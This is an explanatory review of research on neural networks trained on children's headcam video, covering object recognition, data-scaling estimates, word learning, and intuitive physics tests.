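Researchers still use labeled S, though mostly for a different task. Vong and colleagues tested whether their model, CVCL, could match a word to one of four frames. CVCL had learned from S's video together with transcribed speech, and it needed no readout. It picked the correct frame in 61.6% of trials over 22 categories. Because some of these categories overlap, Vong and colleagues also made a version with 15 that do not.

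Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, used the 15-category version as their main test of BabyMind, a model with a built-in tendency to divide scenes into objects. BabyMind scored 72.8% and CVCL 70.2%. The difference is 39 trials out of 1,500, from a single training run of each model, so it could be due to chance. Their results by category come closer to the analysis of mistakes that Reviewer 1 wanted. Guessing would give 25%, and CVCL was right 94% of the time on cars, computers and cribs but only 29% on baskets, 26% on feet and 23% on hands. Silva and colleagues note that items in the weaker categories are often small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Since CVCL has to link words to images, these failures may reflect what it learned about the words as well as what it can recognise in images.

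In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used labeled S for both kinds of test. Their model, BabyCL, goes through S's recordings once, in order, and replays stored frames along the way. One of its three training objectives is a classification loss over segments of video, which they credit partly to the 2020 paper. BabyCL chose the right frame in 43.4% of trials, and a linear readout on its embedding reached 45.7% over 24 categories. CVCL, trained on shuffled data for 400 passes, scored 57.3% and 60.2% on the same tests.

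Vong and Lake have since built test sets for all three children, with 41 categories and 100 trials for each. They took most of the frames from videos they had kept out of training, which removes much of the advantage TC-S had in 2020. For S, however, some videos supplied both test frames and training data.

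## How was the paper received, and has its claim held up?

Orhan, Gupta and Lake concluded that generic learning mechanisms can extract useful high-level visual representations from a small part of one child's visual experience. They did not claim that their networks match a child's vision, or that children learn in the same way. They wrote that the representations "do not strictly correspond to abstract categories" and left open how much closer a generic learner could get to a child's knowledge with larger and richer data. Most of the later work addresses that question, and Orhan and Lake did much of it.

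The authors named four limits: the amount of video was small, the colour changes were artificial, and the networks have no body and receive no speech. Children choose where to look and learn the shapes of things by handling them, and learning the names of objects can change which visual features they use. The missing data, touch and speech probably hold the networks back, while the colour changes help them.

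### How many years of video would it take?

In 2021, Orhan compared temporal classification with DINO as part of an attempt to estimate how much video a network would need to recognise objects as well as people do. The human standard came from an experiment by Russakovsky and colleagues, in which two trained people sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories after seeing 13 labelled examples of each. The right category was missing from one person's five guesses 5.1% of the time and from the other's 12.0% of the time, so Orhan set the target at 90% top-5 accuracy. The networks also got 13 labelled photographs per category.

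With all 1,301 hours of video, both methods reached only about 43%. To estimate how much more they needed, Orhan assumed that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points whenever the amount of video grows tenfold:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(hours of video)

For temporal classification, b is about 7 points per tenfold increase in video. The network was about 47 points short of the target, so it would need almost seven more tenfold increases, or about 8 billion hours (0.9 million years) of video. For DINO, b is under 5 points and the estimate is 1.4 billion years. That estimate is larger partly because DINO did better with very little video, which makes its line flatter.

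| How the network learned the categories | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% of ImageNet's labels, as in the human experiment | 0.9 million years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2% of the labels | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| Linear readout with all the labels | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

These are years of 24 hours, so allowing for eight hours of sleep a day would make them half as long again.

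The estimates depend heavily on the number of labels. Doubling that number cut the estimate about 140-fold for temporal classification and 600-fold for DINO. This matters because the people in the experiment had surely learned the names of many of the objects long before they took part, while the networks had only the labels Orhan gave them. The 3.9-year estimate would fit into a childhood, but it relied on a readout with nearly 1,300 labelled photographs per category, and Orhan did not consider it a fair comparison with people.

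Orhan also extrapolated far beyond the data, measuring accuracy over three tenfold increases in video and extending the line by seven to ten more. The 95% confidence interval for DINO runs from 30 million to 300 billion years. Orhan expected diminishing returns as accuracy approached the human level, and noted that the training video, which included many films, was probably more varied than one person's life. Both would make the true figures larger.

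In *How much human-like visual experience do current SSL algorithms need*, a poster on the same experiment, Orhan asked whether current algorithms could reach human-level recognition from human-like experience and answered "No", but allowed that small changes to the algorithms might be enough. In the paper, Orhan argued that both sides of the nature–nurture debate have something to prove. Empiricists have to show, with numbers, that touch, movement and the other senses carry enough extra information to close the gap. Rationalists, who suspect that evolution supplied what the networks lack, have to show that building in more human-like biases would make the algorithms that much more efficient.

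None of this contradicts the 2020 claim that the representations are useful, but it does make it unlikely that the same kind of network could reach human accuracy just by training on more video.

### Larger networks and sharper images

Two years later, Orhan (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*. The 2021 experiment had varied the amount of video but kept the networks and images small. Its largest network had 88 million parameters, while the human brain, by a conservative estimate, has about 100 trillion connections for vision. Orhan therefore increased the amount of video, network size and image resolution together.

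Orhan trained 78 networks, with 22 million to 633 million parameters, on between half an hour and 4,971 hours of video. They learned by filling in hidden parts of an image, a method called masked autoencoding that works with random cropping alone and so avoids the unrealistic colour changes of 2020. Orhan then fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = (α_n log n + β_n)(α_d log d + β_d)(α_r log r + β_r)

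Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters and r is the number of pixels. The fit determines the α and β values. Because the three bracketed terms are multiplied together, more video helps a large network with sharp images more than it helps a small network with blurry ones.

| | Video | Parameters | Image size | Top-5, about 1% of labels | Top-5, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
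| Best network trained | 5,000 hours | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Projection, everything doubled | 10,000 hours | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Projection, everything quadrupled | 20,000 hours | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Orhan concluded that human-level recognition is achievable from human-like experience without any substantive inductive biases. The 20,000 hours come to about four and a half years of 12-hour days, so a young child could have seen that much. But the projection passes the 90% bar only with 2% of the labels. With as many labels as the people had, it reaches only 83.5%. Orhan reasonably used the larger number to allow for what the people already knew, but it is hard to say how many extra labels would make the comparison fair.

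The best network that Orhan actually trained was 19 points below the target in the easier condition and 30 points below it in the stricter one. But these projections are more trustworthy than those of 2021, because they involve quadrupling each factor rather than multiplying the hours by millions. The new data also agree with the earlier results. When Orhan projected growth only in the amount of video, keeping the network and images small, he again got estimates of 1 million to 100 million years. The 2021 figures may therefore be due more to small networks than to missing innate knowledge.

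Recognising distorted images was harder for the networks. People get 72.3% right on a set of blurred, stylised and otherwise altered ImageNet pictures, while the best network got 28.0%, or 39.0% with extra labels. Even with 25 times as much of everything, it is projected to reach only 45.0%, or 70.6% with the extra labels.

The experiment's training video is also further from a single child's experience than the 2020 paper's was. SAYCam supplied about 10% of it, and 74% came from Ego4D, which 923 people recorded. Orhan argued that the source hardly matters, because networks trained on about 200 hours of either SAYCam or Ego4D had performed very similarly. But thousands of hours from one household would show the same rooms again and again, and a network might learn less from them than from the same amount of video from hundreds of households.

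### One child at a time, with newer methods

In 2024, Orhan and Lake again trained networks on one child's video at a time, using newer algorithms, and evaluated them on nine tests. Seven tests involved recognising objects or places, and two involved marking out which pixels belong to an object. Only one of the nine, labeled S, used frames from the headcam videos. On each test, they divided a network's score by the score of the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet without labels, then averaged the nine results.

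| Training data | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| Child S | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A | 66.5% |
| 200 hours of Ego4D, recorded by adults | 65.6% |
| Child Y | 64.5% |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% |

These results support the 2020 claim more strongly than the original tests did, because most of the new tests had nothing to do with S's home and the three children's results are close together. The table also supports the NeurIPS reviewer's suspicion that ordinary video would work too. Training on YouTube clips gave somewhat better results than training on any child's video, so these averages don't suggest that a child's view is especially good training material.

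Orhan and Lake also examined the embeddings without a readout. They averaged the embeddings of the images in each ImageNet category and plotted the 1,000 averages with similar ones close together. For the network trained on S's video, dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing tended to form separate clusters. In an untrained network, this structure was weak or absent. The labels only determined which images to average, so the network had learned the broad groupings without them.

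Networks trained on headcam video were worse than a network trained on ImageNet at separating objects from their surroundings, and responded more to the background and to surface features such as contours. Results from one of the nine tests, which measures this directly, supported this finding. The test uses videos of 50 objects filmed against several backgrounds, and the readout is tested on backgrounds it has not seen. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, which suggests that a network has to see objects against many backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. When Orhan and Lake trained a different kind of network to complete the lower half of a picture, it matched colours, textures and rough outlines but could not draw convincing legs on a dog.

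Orhan and Lake took the results to suggest that children may not need an innate ability to segment objects or an innate tendency to group things by kind. They left open whether a network could reach a human understanding of objects just by seeing more, or would need biases specific to objects. They also noted that the results may overestimate what a child could learn without innate help, because the brain probably can't use the networks' training procedure, or underestimate it, because the networks learn passively while children act on the world and choose what to look at.

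The psychologist Lei Yuan responded to Orhan and Lake's 2024 study in a journal commentary, *Beyond learnability*. Yuan accepted that they had shown it to be computationally plausible for children to learn sophisticated visual representations without built-in biases, and that this challenges the need for innate constraints. Yuan added that the results suggest similarity alone may be a powerful route to categories, whereas some theories hold that children learn categories mainly by learning names.

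Yuan was less troubled by artificial changes to the training images than Orhan, Gupta and Lake had been. A child who pushes a spoon around a plate sees it from many angles, and rotating or cropping a picture may imitate this. The argument is stronger for cropping than for converting images to greyscale. Yuan also suggested that children's views may be more efficient training material than ImageNet because they contain many natural variations of the same object. Orhan and Lake's figures don't support this, since a network trained on about 3.5 million frames of S's video did no better than one trained on roughly 130,000 ImageNet photographs.

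### A network that needs no labelled readout

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), a Stanford team that includes SAYCam co-creator Michael Frank, give a more mixed verdict on this line of work. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, they call modern self-supervised learning a "glass half full" as an account of development. When trained on children's video, such methods do much better than older ones, but they remain far from human abilities and do much worse than when trained on ImageNet. The team also objects that each task needs its own readout, trained on labels that no child receives, and this objection applies fully to the 2020 paper.

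Their alternative trains a network on pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. The network is given all of the first frame and scattered patches covering a tenth of the second frame, and it predicts the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame shows what things look like, the patches mainly add information about how things have moved.

After training, the researchers get answers from the network by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup and identify the rest of it as the pixels the network predicts will move with that patch. To judge depth, they give the network views from a left and a right camera and measure how far each point shifts between them, since near points shift more.

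Trained on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, the network could tell which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. It was competitive at tracking motion with specialised systems trained on labels, and it rivalled some of them at segmenting objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, slightly less video than SAYCam has for A or Y, did about as well on most tasks. Training on that child's recordings only once, in order of the child's age, gave similar results.

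Some parts of this learner are more generic than others. The training task contains nothing about objects, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers hide parts of the two frames, and hiding equal shares of both made them substantially worse. The procedure for finding objects is more specific still, because it assumes that whatever moves together is one thing. That is close to cohesion, one of the principles that Spelke and Kinzler consider innate. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the architecture, the learning algorithm and the readout procedures are innate and everything the network represents comes from experience. They argue that this position challenges accounts with extensive innate knowledge, but it also concedes more to nativism than Orhan, Gupta and Lake did.

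The tasks also differ. A network can outline a cat and judge its distance without grouping it with other cats, and Aw and colleagues say they leave open how named concepts arise. Their results therefore add to what networks have been shown to learn from one child's video, but they neither confirm nor replace the 2020 result on categories.

### Brains, words, actions and physics

Other researchers have used children's video to study different abilities. Around the time of the 2020 paper, Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on SAYCam video from several children and used the networks to predict neural responses in the ventral visual system, the part of the brain that recognises objects.

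Vong and colleagues had addressed the missing language with CVCL, which learned from 61 hours of S's video and speech. Vong and Lake then repeated the experiment with all three children. Their best networks matched words to pictures 51% of the time for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A, compared with 25% for guessing. They suspect that A's score was lower because the parents in A's recordings often talked about things out of view. The evidence on language is mixed, however, because Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoBabyVLM* that networks trained on BabyView's video and speech performed near chance on a broader test of words and grammar.

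Orhan, Wang and colleagues extended the claim to actions. They chose ten simple actions that a 30-month-old would be expected to understand and gave 50 labelled clips of each to a network trained on S's video. The network's five guesses included the right action 56% of the time, against 3% by chance.

Physical events have been much harder for these networks. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether networks trained on SAYCam could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. Two networks scored 50% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 96% for people. A network trained on more than a million hours of other video scored only 52%, so the small amount of children's video can't be the whole explanation.

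Even apparent successes on such tests need checking. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, examined whether a network's prediction errors rise at the place and time of the impossible event. On one set of videos about continuity, the idea that objects travel along unbroken paths, a SAYCam-trained network picked out the impossible event about 80% of the time when they averaged its errors over the whole scene, but 54% of the time when they counted only the errors where the event happened.
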